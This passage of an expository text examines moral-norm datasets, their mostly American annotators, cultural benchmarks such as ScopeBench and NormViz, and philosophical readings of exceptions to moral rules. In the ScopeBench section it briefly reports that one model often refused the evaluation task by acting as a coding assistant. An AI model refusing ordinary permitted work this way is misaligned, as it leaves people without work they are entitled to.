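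Other collections reuse what these workers wrote. Moral Stories builds its stories around their rules, the defeasible rules of thumb reuse the actions they described, and most of the Commonsense Norm Bank comes from their work. Other annotators wrote the rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus, but they all lived in the United States too. Testing a model on several of these collections therefore adds little evidence about whether it matches the judgments of people elsewhere.

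### Volunteers from other countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) posted 300 actions from Social Chemistry 101 on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. There, 612 volunteers gave 11,294 ratings on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across this task and a second one on hate speech, the study had 1,096 participants from 87 countries.

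The researchers averaged the ratings of each action within a group, such as people who had lived longest in Latin America. They then correlated these averages separately with the collection's own labels, Delphi's answers and GPT-4's answers. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The region names in the table are the study's, taken from the World Values Survey.

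| Where people had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry 101 | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
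| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and both models fit Western, white, college-educated and younger people best. The regional figures support the claim about Western people only for English-speaking countries, because the Confucian group matched the labels better than either Protestant or Catholic Europe. Delphi fitted the Baltic group best, but that result is based on only 140 ratings.

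Group size matters because an average of a few ratings is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. If *n* people rate each action and *a* measures how well individual raters agree, a standard approximation is:

```
reliability of the average = n × a / (1 + (n − 1) × a)
observed correlation       = true correlation × √reliability
```

Native English speakers' ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the labels, compared with 0.62 for everyone else's. Each action had about 24 ratings from native speakers and 7 from the others, and agreement among raters was 0.51 and 0.40 respectively. With these values, two groups that truly matched the labels equally well would show correlations of 0.76 and about 0.70, so noise could explain a little under half of the gap. The rest probably reflects different judgments. The Latin American figures are too uncertain for a firm conclusion, and none of them passed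 the study's test of statistical significance.

The choice of actions also affects the result. All 300 came from entries that the original workers had marked as controversial, meaning they expected about half of people to agree. Groups should differ more on these than on actions like hitting a stranger. Women, for example, rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad on average, while men's average was closer to "okay". But the workers were guessing what would be controversial among people they knew. If nearly all Americans accept a norm that most people elsewhere reject, the workers would have marked it as having near-universal agreement, and the study would have missed it.

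A correlation also ignores overall severity. If people in one country rated every action one step worse than the labels, the correlation would still be 1. A model could therefore get a perfect correlation for that country and still call acts acceptable that people there consider rude.

### What people argue about on Reddit

The forum r/AmItheAsshole supplied situations for Social Chemistry 101 and is the source of Scruples, another part of the Norm Bank. Scruples has 625,000 evaluations of 32,000 dilemmas, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). Studies of the forum therefore give a fair idea of what these collections contain.

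Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 of its posts and 11 million comments in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. People first spent over 1,300 hours sorting a sample of posts and developing a list of 29 types of dilemma. The researchers then trained a program on 5,090 labelled posts and used it to label the rest. A post could belong to several types.

| What the person may have done | Share of posts |
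|---|---|
| Something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Overreacted to someone's behaviour | 35.7% |
| Failed to do what someone in a relationship expects | 24.0% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
| Been rude | 21.2% |
| Told a hurtful truth | 14.3% |
| Had an objectionable private feeling | 12.7% |
| Broken a promise | 9.0% |
| Violated someone's privacy | 2.3% |

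Much of this conduct falls outside the usual subject matter of moral theory. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) likewise found that many of the forum's dilemmas involve areas of life not traditionally considered moral. The moral foundations label in Social Chemistry 101 may therefore describe some of its material poorly. Yudkin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the five foundations and lying, privacy violations or failing to do what a relative expects. However, they measured the foundations by counting words, and a description of a lie about a birthday present need not contain any words about fairness or harm.

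To check whether the forum is typical, the researchers asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that made them worry they were in the wrong. Across the 29 types, the correlation between frequency on the forum and frequency in this sample was 0.73, which is strong but leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Accidental harm was the most common type in the sample, ahead of disputes about what a relationship permits. Privacy violations appeared in more than 10% of the accounts, at least four times their share on the forum, although some of that difference could come from coding.

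Social Chemistry 101 probably overrepresents quarrels between partners and relatives, and underrepresents accidental harm and prying. Family matters were the largest cluster of forum posts, at 21%, and weddings alone accounted for 4.2%. Dilemmas about fair procedure, public misconduct and reporting someone to an authority were more common among people who were not close. The forum's users are also young, since 44% of people on Reddit are between 18 and 29.

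### Conduct that nobody disputes

People post on the forum when they are unsure, or when someone has told them they were wrong. Suppose a thousand people run a blender at 5am. Most wake nobody, a few get a complaint, and one of those few asks Reddit about it. The replies show how readers judge that disputed case, but not how often early blending causes trouble or what people think of the other 999 cases.

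This selection also makes the verdicts hard to compare. On average, 31% of verdicts went against the person who posted, but the share was 45% for posts about cheating in a situation of trust and 39% for posts about intentional harm. Yudkin and colleagues take this as qualified evidence that honesty matters a great deal to people, but they point out that the worst harms are probably missing because nobody needs to ask about them. Only 24% of verdicts went against people who had failed to do what someone expected of them. Those who obviously neglected a child or a friend may never have posted, so the low figure doesn't show that people rarely condemn neglect.

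The survey of 510 Americans has the same limitation, because it asked for one experience that had caused worry. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) reports moral content in 4.7% of recorded samples of everyday conversation and 2.2% of Facebook posts, though people estimated that it came up in 21.5% of their interactions. Moral talk seems to be memorable, so studies that rely on memory will exaggerate how often it occurs.

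A norm can apply even when nobody mentions it. People stand in line, lower their voices in a hospital and leave a stranger's sandwich alone, mostly without discussing it. Forum posts and recordings capture these norms poorly, and an AI system that lacks them would be very hard to live with. It works better to ask people about a fixed list of ordinary behaviours in ordinary settings, as Strimling and colleagues did to get ratings for laughing and reading. Another method is to ask people repeatedly during the day. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* describes a study in which 12- to 18-year-olds used their phones to report moral experiences as they happened, including things they thought were right as well as wrong.

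### Local or universal?

Some everyday judgments are similar in distant countries, as Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) report in *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*. Others hold only in certain places, so a norm collection is more useful if it marks which ones are local.

ScopeBench labels norms as universal or culture-specific and tests whether models can distinguish the two. Its 975 universal norms come from human-rights treaties, medical ethics, theories of values and older AI datasets. Its 2,348 culture-specific norms cover 49 countries and come from existing collections and a survey of residents. Coverage is uneven, with 388 norms for Indonesia, 40 for the United States and 4 for Iran.

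Liang and colleagues tested 21 models from seven families. When the models saw only the text of a norm, none called a specific norm universal more than 7.6% of the time. The share of universal norms that they called specific ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. The best model labelled 98.1% of all the norms correctly, while two people, with a third to settle disagreements, scored 94% on a sample of 100.

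An ambiguity in the word "universal" may explain part of this variation. The paper defines a universal norm as one that binds everyone, whatever their culture. Its instructions to annotators describe a standard that different cultures broadly recognise and uphold, and its prompt to the models describes a norm that applies across most societies. The ban on torture is universal in the first sense even if many governments ignore it. A model's answer of "specific" for a rule of medical ethics may concern only how many societies follow the rule, not whether they all should.

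The main error reversed when the researchers asked about one country at a time, for example, whether a norm was specifically tied to Japan. Models then almost never tied a universal norm to a country, but Llama 4 Maverick tied 33% of the specific norms to at least one wrong country. Some of these answers may be correct. ScopeBench lists the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as a Chinese norm, but people in Japan observe it too. Because the format allows only one source country per norm, a "yes" for Japan is scored as a mistake.

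In the last test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each containing a false claim about where a norm applies, and the 21 models had to assess whether each statement was accurate. GPT-5.5 then classified a response as harmful if it accepted the false claim or added other incorrect guidance. The ranges below exclude Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task because it responded as if it were a coding assistant.

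| False claim | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| A universal norm belongs to one culture | 48–87% |
| A specific norm belongs to a neighbouring country | 44–71% |
| A specific norm applies to everyone | 4–17% |
| All statements | 29–51% |

Accuracy at labelling norms did not predict these results. The six models that labelled at least 97% of norms correctly gave harmful responses 40% to 42% of the time, while GPT-4.1, the least accurate at labelling, did so 38% of the time. Across all 21 models, the correlation was only 0.09. Apparently, a model can correctly label a norm as universal and still not dispute a prompt that presents it as a local custom.

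The highest figures need some caution, however. GPT-5.5 had to write statements that sounded plausible and gave no sign of being wrong. If one of them said that Canadians consider it wrong to torture prisoners, a model that called it accurate would be right, because the sentence doesn't deny that others think so too. Liang and colleagues checked the classifications against human judgments and two other models and found good agreement, but those checks don't establish that every statement was false. The tested models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which stronger models have since replaced.

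### Tags for culture and kind

A label of "universal" or "specific" doesn't describe what kind of norm an entry contains. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, propose six tags for this purpose. The blender norm might look like this:

```
cultural context:       United States
situational context:    situation-specific (early morning, neighbours nearby)
interactional context:  human–human
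domain of conduct:      behaviour
mode of articulation:   prescriptive
basis of adherence:     informal
```

The last tag separates norms that people learn from one another from those in a law or an organisation's rules. The interactional context, the most original of the six tags, records whether a norm governs how people treat each other, how a chatbot treats its user, or both. In one of the paper's examples, Canadians avoid asking about a person's wealth, relationships or politics unless invited to, a norm that both people and chatbots can break. Norms about physical acts currently apply only between people, though a norm about using a blender would also apply to a kitchen robot.

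Some of the tags are hard to apply consistently. Cheng and colleagues say that the mode of articulation depends on wording and that commands are prescriptive, but they tag "One must always address the eldest in the household in a polite manner" as purely descriptive. They also tag a Chilean norm about punctuality as general, although it sets different standards for parties and business meetings.

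Yerukola and colleagues use simpler labels in NormViz, their collection of paired pictures: appropriate, inappropriate and neutral. The neutral label is valuable because it covers conduct that nobody would ask a forum to judge. It was also difficult for models. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the 21 tested, classified both pictures correctly in 25.3% of the 3,272 pairs, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raised the best score to 45.3%, so misreading the images was only part of the problem.

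NormViz covers 16 countries, with 410 pairs for Vietnam, 344 for China and 92 for the United States. Yerukola and colleagues attribute this uneven coverage partly to their sources and partly to a theory that some cultures communicate more through gestures and objects, while Americans rely more on words. How researchers ask for norms may also matter. The ScopeBench survey asked residents for conduct that might be unfamiliar to outsiders. That question elicits customs involving chopsticks and gift plates, but is unlikely to elicit ordinary rules such as not waking the neighbours. As a result, the collections include American norms about chores, friendship and smoothies, but mostly customs from other countries.

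### Native judgments of translated problems

Another approach is to give people in different places the same problems. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, did this for UniMoral with speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three people per language read each dilemma and chose between two actions. For some dilemmas, they also explained their choice and rated how much factors such as emotions, relationships and politeness had influenced it. Every participant filled in questionnaires about moral and cultural values.

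UniMoral collected judgments from native speakers of each language, but the dilemmas they judged were originally in English. A language model wrote 144 of them, based on 16 scenarios from established psychological tests, and the other 200 came from Reddit. The researchers then machine-translated them all and checked the translations by hand. The data can therefore show how Hindi speakers respond to problems from an English-language forum, but not which problems they would have raised themselves. The groups are also small, with roughly 110 people per language, an estimate based on the number of dilemmas each person received. The Arabic speakers could come from any of some twenty countries.

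Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ONE MODEL, MANY MORALS*, used UniMoral to test 13 openly available models against each language's own majority answers. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The dilemmas were translated from English, which could explain some of the English advantage, although Farid and colleagues describe the dataset as native to all six languages and conclude that translation can't explain it. People chose the two actions about equally often, so guessing should score around 0.5. The Hindi score is well below that, which suggests a problem with the translations or the answer format, in addition to any gaps in the models' knowledge of what Hindi speakers value.

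### Many averages in place of one

Labeling norms by country repeats the problem of a single American average for each country. "In Indonesia, people do X" treats more than 270 million people as if they all behaved alike, and a model that learns such sentences may apply them to an Indonesian user who disagrees. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can reinforce stereotypes. Santy and colleagues likewise criticize their own method because averaging within a group hides the differences between its members. Those differences are large, with agreement among people from English-speaking countries at only 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

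One reply is that a country is a practical stand-in for a culture. Yerukola and colleagues argue that people in a country share a history and much of their daily experience. Cheng and colleagues note that their cultural tag could instead name a subculture or a whole region. Using countries is a reasonable starting point. A rough idea of Japanese manners helps a visitor to Japan more than knowledge of American manners does, provided the visitor doesn't assume it describes each person there.

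Researchers also reply that they use local annotators and require a majority. This guards against outsiders' mistakes but says little about how many people hold the norm. Suppose 60% of a country finds a gesture offensive and 40% finds it harmless. The chance that at least two out of three randomly chosen people call it offensive is:

```
0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648
```

The majority would label the gesture harmless about a third of the time. Either label would look equally authoritative in the dataset, and a reader could not tell from it that the country is divided.

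A better approach is to keep individual answers, along with some information about who gave them. Santy and colleagues recommend publishing separate annotations instead of a single verdict, and UniMoral's questionnaires let researchers group people by their values as well as their language. An entry could then record that 84% of apartment residents but only 50% of farmers think running the blender is rude.

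Measuring how opinion divides on a norm requires many judgments. Estimating a share near 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 people. Doing this for four groups in each of ScopeBench's 49 countries would require almost 18,000 judgments of a single norm, more than five times the number of norms in the whole collection. Researchers who want to know how opinion divides will have to study far fewer norms, as Strimling and colleagues did.

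## Whether short norms can state moral knowledge that has exceptions

A poker player with a worthless hand tells the table that she has a flush, and everyone folds. On the face of it she has lied, but she has done nothing wrong. Most people who agree with this also think that lying is wrong. If they are right about both, "Lying is wrong" can't mean that every lie is wrong. "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" seems to have exceptions too, since a farmer who lives alone would disturb nobody. Whether a program can apply these sentences to a case that nobody has judged depends on what they mean.

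Philosophers have read them in at least four ways.

| Reading | What makes "Lying is wrong" true | The poker lie | A new lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal law | Every lie is wrong | Refutes the norm | Wrong |
| Pro tanto consideration | Being a lie always counts against an act | Something outweighs the lie | Wrong if nothing else matters, otherwise a matter of judgment |
| Hedged principle | Lies are wrong when they have a certain feature, such as betraying trust | Lacks the feature | Wrong if it has the feature |
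| Generic | Disputed, but not the share of lies that are wrong | An ordinary exception | No verdict from the norm alone |

### Laws and weights

A short norm is easiest for a program to use when it is read as a universal law. If every lie is wrong and this is a lie, then this is wrong. Thakral's *Moral principles as generics* recounts that the philosopher R. M. Hare held in 1963 that all moral inference takes this form. But a single harmless lie refutes the law. Its defenders can insist that a poker player who bluffs acts wrongly, as a very strict follower of Kant might, or they can rewrite the law as "Every lie outside a game is wrong". The new version needs another exception for surprise parties, and another for lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding.

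W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that moral principles state pro tanto considerations, which others can outweigh. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* lists Ross's basic duties, which include keeping promises, repairing wrongs, being just, helping others and not harming them. Ross thought that people learn these duties from a few cases. They notice, for example, that an act is right because it is just, and then grasp that justice always counts in an act's favour. On his view, exceptions arise only when duties conflict, and the outweighed duty still counts.

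Ross's view fits the parent who runs a blender at 5am to feed a sick child and still owes the neighbour an apology. It fits poker less well, since nobody expects a player to apologize for bluffing. A follower of Ross could reply that a bluff isn't really a lie, because the players have agreed to mislead one another. That saves the principle, but only by making the definition of a lie depend on what people have agreed to.

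In Ross's theory, when only one duty applies, it determines what to do. When several conflict, someone has to judge which matters most, and Ross gives no formula for this. Furlan quotes Henry Richardson's complaint that such balancing is arbitrary and lacks a rational basis. ValuePrism also leaves such conflicts unresolved, because it lists considerations without giving a verdict.

### Principles with a built-in condition

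In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen observes that if lying is a reason against an act, something must explain why. He calls this explanation the normative basis. It might be that lying undermines people's trust in each other's word, or that the listener is owed the truth. Under a hedged principle, being a lie counts against an act, provided that the act has the feature that serves as the normative basis. A lie without that feature is a legitimate exception.

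Väyrynen borrows the example of the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie. If the norm against lying is based on trust, these lies are harmless as long as they don't make people less trusting outside the game. If it is based on what the listener is owed, they are harmless because the players knew what they had agreed to. Both explanations also excuse the poker player for deceiving her opponents, but not for lying to her husband afterwards about how much she lost.

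The blender norm would look like this:

```
Running a blender at 5am is rude,
provided that it has the feature that makes early blending rude.
```

This sounds empty until somebody names the feature. Two candidates give different verdicts:

| Case | If the feature is waking someone | If the feature is disregard for the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer who lives alone | Not rude | Not rude |
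| The neighbour is deaf, but the person with the blender doesn't know | Not rude | Rude |
| The parent of the sick child wakes a neighbour | Rude | Not rude |

A hedged principle therefore yields a verdict on a new case only when it comes with a view about why the conduct is wrong. Väyrynen thinks a rough view is often enough. Someone who can't say exactly why free expression matters may still know that the reason covers criticism of the government, and so can judge many new cases correctly. This seems right about people, but a program that has only the sentence stating the principle lacks even a rough view.

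One objection is that the feature makes the original norm redundant, because if waking people is what's rude, the blender is incidental. Väyrynen replies that a fact can be a derivative reason against an act when the act is a way of doing something else that one should avoid. Running the blender is a way of waking the neighbours, so the norm against it can be true without being basic.

Particularists, who doubt that morality depends on principles, object that lying may be wrong for different reasons in different cases. A hedged principle about lying would then be false, because it refers to a single basis. Väyrynen discusses the same problem for promises and answers that one sentence can express two principles, each with its own basis. If so, a sentence in a norm collection may stand for several norms, and the entry doesn't show which one its writer meant.

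### Lying is wrong, and tigers are striped

A generic is a generalization that doesn't state a quantity. "Tigers are striped" is still true if someone finds a tiger without stripes, and how many members of a group have a trait doesn't determine whether the generic is true. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only fertile females do, and "Ticks carry Lyme disease", although about 1% of ticks are infected. They reject "Books are paperbacks", although most books are.

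Thakral argues that moral principles are generics because, like generics, they tolerate exceptions and do not indicate how many cases fit. If someone asks how many thefts are wrong, "most" is a sensible answer, but "stealing is wrong" is not. A standard linguistic test also supports this view. Adding "usually" to a generic changes its meaning only slightly, and "Stealing is usually wrong" sounds close in meaning to "Stealing is wrong".

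The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, as Thakral accepts. A convinced Kantian will hear a large difference between "wrong" and "usually wrong". Hedged principles also allow exceptions without specifying how often they occur, so these two properties don't distinguish generics from hedged principles. Thakral also claims that generics best explain why principles vary so much in strictness. "Bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions, and the same may be true of "Torturing babies is wrong", while "Stealing is wrong" has many. All of these sentences have the same form, so a program can't tell from the wording which norms have exceptions.

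It is still an open question what makes a moral generic true. Adam Lerner and Sarah-Jane Leslie propose that a generic states a characteristic property, one that helps explain why particular acts are wrong, and Thakral finds this promising. On this proposal, a norm can be false rather than just have many exceptions. Their example of a false norm is that sex outside a religious marriage is wrong. But people who disagree about that norm will also disagree about what explains the cases, so the proposal won't settle their argument.

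### The particularist argument

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended the most radical form of particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out the main argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A feature that counts against one act can count in favour of another, or not count at all.
2. A principle fixes how a feature counts wherever it occurs.
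3. So principles do not determine what is right.

The same consideration can count against an action in one situation and in favour of it in another. Waking the neighbours is a reason not to run a blender at 5am, but if the building is on fire, it is a reason to make as much noise as possible. Particularists distinguish a reason from the background conditions that determine whether it applies and how strong it is.

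Generalists can reply that this description of the reason is incomplete. They can say the full reason against running the blender is that it wakes people who have no need to be awake, which counts against an act in every case. Particularists answer that if reasons include so many facts, the same reason will hardly ever occur twice, and it is doubtful that people act on such reasons at all.

The first premise may also not hold for some features. Rebecca Stangl argues that virtues can count against an act, but that vices never count in its favour. If she is right and rudeness is a vice, rudeness always counts against an act, and the exceptions concern only which acts are rude. Dancy disagrees, and holds that almost every concept of this kind can count in favour of some acts and against others.

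The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. A feature's effect can vary and still follow a principle, because the principle can include the conditions under which the feature counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Kant, as read by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. On this reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if reasons vary in this way, any principle that happened to fit them would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures don't count.

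McKeever and Ridge reject the particularist conclusion because wise people judge unfamiliar cases well. They argue that wise people could hardly do this reliably unless a limited number of features mattered in regular ways. Critics answer that people gain much other knowledge without principles, and that even wise people may fail when circumstances are strange enough. Good judges seem simply to see what is right, but this does little to support particularism, because fluent speakers also simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules.

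Particularists hold that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. Selim Berker objects that, if they are right, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

### Can anyone list the exceptions?

According to the uncodifiability thesis, which Furlan defends, no finite or reasonable list can contain all the exceptions to a moral principle. A common method in medical ethics is to make principles more specific so that they conflict less often. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the field's best-known textbook, at first resolved conflicts between their four principles by weighing them, but adopted this method in later editions. If the thesis is true, nobody can make the principles specific enough to cover every exception.

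Väyrynen also doubts that anyone can complete the list of exceptions. Philosophers of science have had little success listing the conditions under which rough scientific generalizations hold, and he sees no reason to expect ethics to be easier. An incomplete list is a poor guide because the missing exceptions may be unlike the ones on it. Even a complete list wouldn't explain why its items belong on it. Replacing the list with "unless something prevents it" is no better, since that is true of every norm and doesn't help anyone recognise exceptions.

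McKeever and Ridge, the main critics of the uncodifiability thesis, hold that practical wisdom involves a manageable set of principles without hedges. Their position is more plausible than it may sound, because a single condition can cover many cases. NormBank's vocabulary allows trillions of combinations for a single behavior, but "nobody nearby is asleep" covers a huge number of them. The large count is therefore weak evidence for the thesis, which depends on new kinds of relevant fact continuing to turn up, such as the candy cigarettes that no menu of roles and ages includes.

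Väyrynen thinks the outcome of this debate matters less than both sides suppose, because someone who knows why lying is wrong can recognise a new exception without a list of exceptions. Rao and colleagues record similar knowledge in the reasons they attach to their contexts.

Richard Holton takes a middle position. He accepts that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but denies that any finite set of principles explains them all. On his view, "Lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie and *that's it*, the act is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. A program would have great trouble applying this short clause, because a description of a lie rarely includes the fact that everyone is playing poker. A program that assumes anything unmentioned is false will conclude "that's it" too soon.

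### Generics or default rules

Another way to handle exceptions is to treat norms as defaults, as the philosopher John Horty does with moral principles. On his account, we can presume that a lie is wrong unless some complicating factor interferes, and stronger defaults override weaker ones. The calculus that manages Karli's medical records resolves conflicts in a similar way.

Thakral objects that a true generic doesn't justify even a presumption about a particular case. Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus and Buzzy is a mosquito, but nobody should conclude that Buzzy carries the virus. "Frogs jump" doesn't justify concluding that Kermit jumps either, though that inference looks better. If one knows that most frogs jump, that knowledge supports the conclusion and the generic adds nothing. If one doesn't, the generic leaves open how many frogs jump, so it can't show that Kermit probably does.

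A defender of defaults might say that, in the world as it is, the presumption that a lie is wrong will usually be correct. Thakral replies, following Dancy, that it would be a strange coincidence if normal cases outnumbered abnormal ones by enough to support all of moral judgment. He also suggests that a common reasoning mistake could explain why moral defaults are attractive. People tend to infer the matching universal statement from a true generic, even "All ducks lay eggs" from "Ducks lay eggs".

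This argument is strong against a default that rests on frequency, but a default can have another basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dancy's own suggestion, using the example of pain. If pain isn't bad in some case, something must explain why, while pain that is bad needs no further explanation. By the same reasoning, a person who lies and claims an exception owes an explanation. That is a good rule for arguments between people, but it doesn't show that the next lie is likely to be wrong.

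In *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004), Väyrynen reaches a compatible result from the other side of the debate. He accepts that someone who knows that "Birds fly" can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. But the inference relies on assumptions about the surroundings, and no theory of reasons can settle how often those assumptions hold.

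The blender norm shows what this means for a program. Suppose early blending is rude only when it wakes someone, and compare a thousand uses in a block of flats with a thousand on farms. The figures are invented:

| | Flats | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of a blender at 5am | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses that wake someone | 900 | 20 |
| How often "rude" is the right verdict | 90% | 2% |

"It is rude to run a blender at 5am" could be true as a generic in both columns. A program that applies it as a verdict will usually be right in the flats and almost always wrong on the farms. The agreement labels in Social Chemistry 101 can't correct this, because the share of people who accept a sentence is different from the share of cases it fits. Everyone, including the farmers, might accept the blender norm even though it fits almost no cases on the farms.

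Thakral still sees uses for moral generics. They can explain why a particular theft was wrong, and they are probably how children first learn morality, since children master generics before words like "all" and "most". A norm collection could similarly identify considerations for a program to examine, but the program would need other information to reach a verdict.

### When people accept queue-jumping

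Philosophers mostly rely on their own judgment about which exceptions are legitimate. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked other people about the everyday rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), an airport security line (6) or a bathroom line (7). At the deli, for example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and wants another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich.

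For each scenario, participants answered yes or no when asked whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the person cutting, the people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone in line together. Finally, they estimated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation cut in line. Half gave their verdicts first and half gave their estimates first, but the order made no detectable difference.

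The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees across the scenarios. Awad and colleagues argue that no simple rule explains this pattern. If people followed the rule "never cut", acceptance would be low in every scenario. The rule "cut only if you don't want the main service" would allow cutting to get a spoon but not a sandwich, so acceptance would be near-total in some scenarios and almost zero in others.

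That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because each person could answer only yes or no, so the degrees appear only when the answers are combined. If half the participants followed one simple rule and half followed another, the combined results would also be graded. People might also share a rule but apply it differently. Awad and colleagues note that the "main service" of a deli could be selling food or anything the cashier does, and a request for a spoon counts as the main service only under the broader definition.

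People were less likely to accept cutting in line when they expected it to leave others worse off. Their verdicts were most closely related to their answers about everyone doing it, while the benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. This suggests that people consider how much an exception would harm others and whether they could allow it to everybody. But the direction of influence is uncertain, because someone who already disapproves of a queue-jumper may give a higher estimate of the harm.

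Verdicts also differed between the airport and the other two places. The place itself may not have mattered, though, because the reasons for cutting in line also differed. For example, catching a plane was not a reason in the deli cases.

### When context moves language models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how added context affects language models, using 302 dilemmas in which a person can keep or break one of ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. One type states the good that breaking the rule would do, another describes the victims' suffering, and the third replaces strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the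 hostages become "your family".

Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with the wording of the question and the order of the options varied. The main measure was:

```
shift = share of answers that break the rule, with the variation
        − share of answers that break the rule, without it
```

Without the variations, most models usually kept the rules. With them, nearly all broke the rules more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rules more strictly at the start were no more resistant. The average shift depended on the rule:

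| Rule | Benefits spelled out | Suffering described | Someone close affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Do not deceive | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do not break the law | 10.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | 13.4 | – | 15.7 |
| Do not cheat | 0.4 | – | – |

The figures are percentage points, and a dash marks combinations of rule and variation with fewer than five dilemmas. Of the 24 combinations with enough dilemmas to test, 21 showed a clear shift toward breaking the rule.

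The direction of the shift is unsurprising, because the researchers designed every variation to favour breaking the rule. They included no variations that favoured keeping it and added no irrelevant text for comparison, so some of the shift could come simply from adding text. Some variations also changed the facts. The version of the hostage dilemma that spells out the benefits adds that killing the leader could prevent further crimes. A model that gives weight to this is responding to a new reason, as a good judge would.

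In a survey of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, the same kinds of variation also increased rule-breaking. The average shift over 20 dilemmas was 12 points when someone close was affected, 11 when the text described suffering and 8 when it spelled out benefits. Spelling out benefits had the largest effect on most models. Sauter and Schirmer treat this as a difference between people and models, but the margins of error for the three human figures overlap heavily, so the order among people is uncertain. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have made benefits count for less.

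A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted its agreement with them about exceptions. GPT-4o mini matched the majority view on 65% of the original dilemmas, the highest rate of any model. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched it on only 35%, but its shifts in response to benefits and suffering followed people's more closely. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a score on plain cases still doesn't show whether a model makes exceptions where people do.

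### A pattern that several theories can explain

Both experiments suggest that exceptions are systematic. Similar facts move judgments in the same direction across many scenarios, and estimates of harm to others help predict which queue-jumpers people excuse. This makes it less likely that people decide each case by whim and gives some support to McKeever and Ridge's idea that a limited number of features matter in regular ways. But 25 scenarios about queues and three kinds of added context can't show that the features are few enough to list.

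The results also do not favour one reading of "Cutting in line is wrong" over the others. A follower of Ross can say that the diabetic's need outweighs the rule. Väyrynen could say that cutting is wrong because it treats the others unfairly, and that asking for a spoon isn't unfair. For Thakral, the norm is a true generic, so exceptions are to be expected. A particularist can accept the regularities too, since a feature that can count for or against an act may still usually count the same way. Even someone who believes in a universal law can reply that the participants were wrong. No survey could refute that reply, and Awad and colleagues present their work as descriptive ethics.

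Researchers could help separate Ross's view from Väyrynen's by asking instead whether the person who cut in line owes the others an apology. If the rule still counts but something outweighs it, the diabetic should at least apologize, as should the parent with the blender. If the rule's point is missing, as it may be for the customer with the dropped spoon, no apology is owed. People may well answer differently in the two cases, which would suggest that some exceptions fit Ross's account and others Väyrynen's.

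## What a short norm leaves out of a moral judgment

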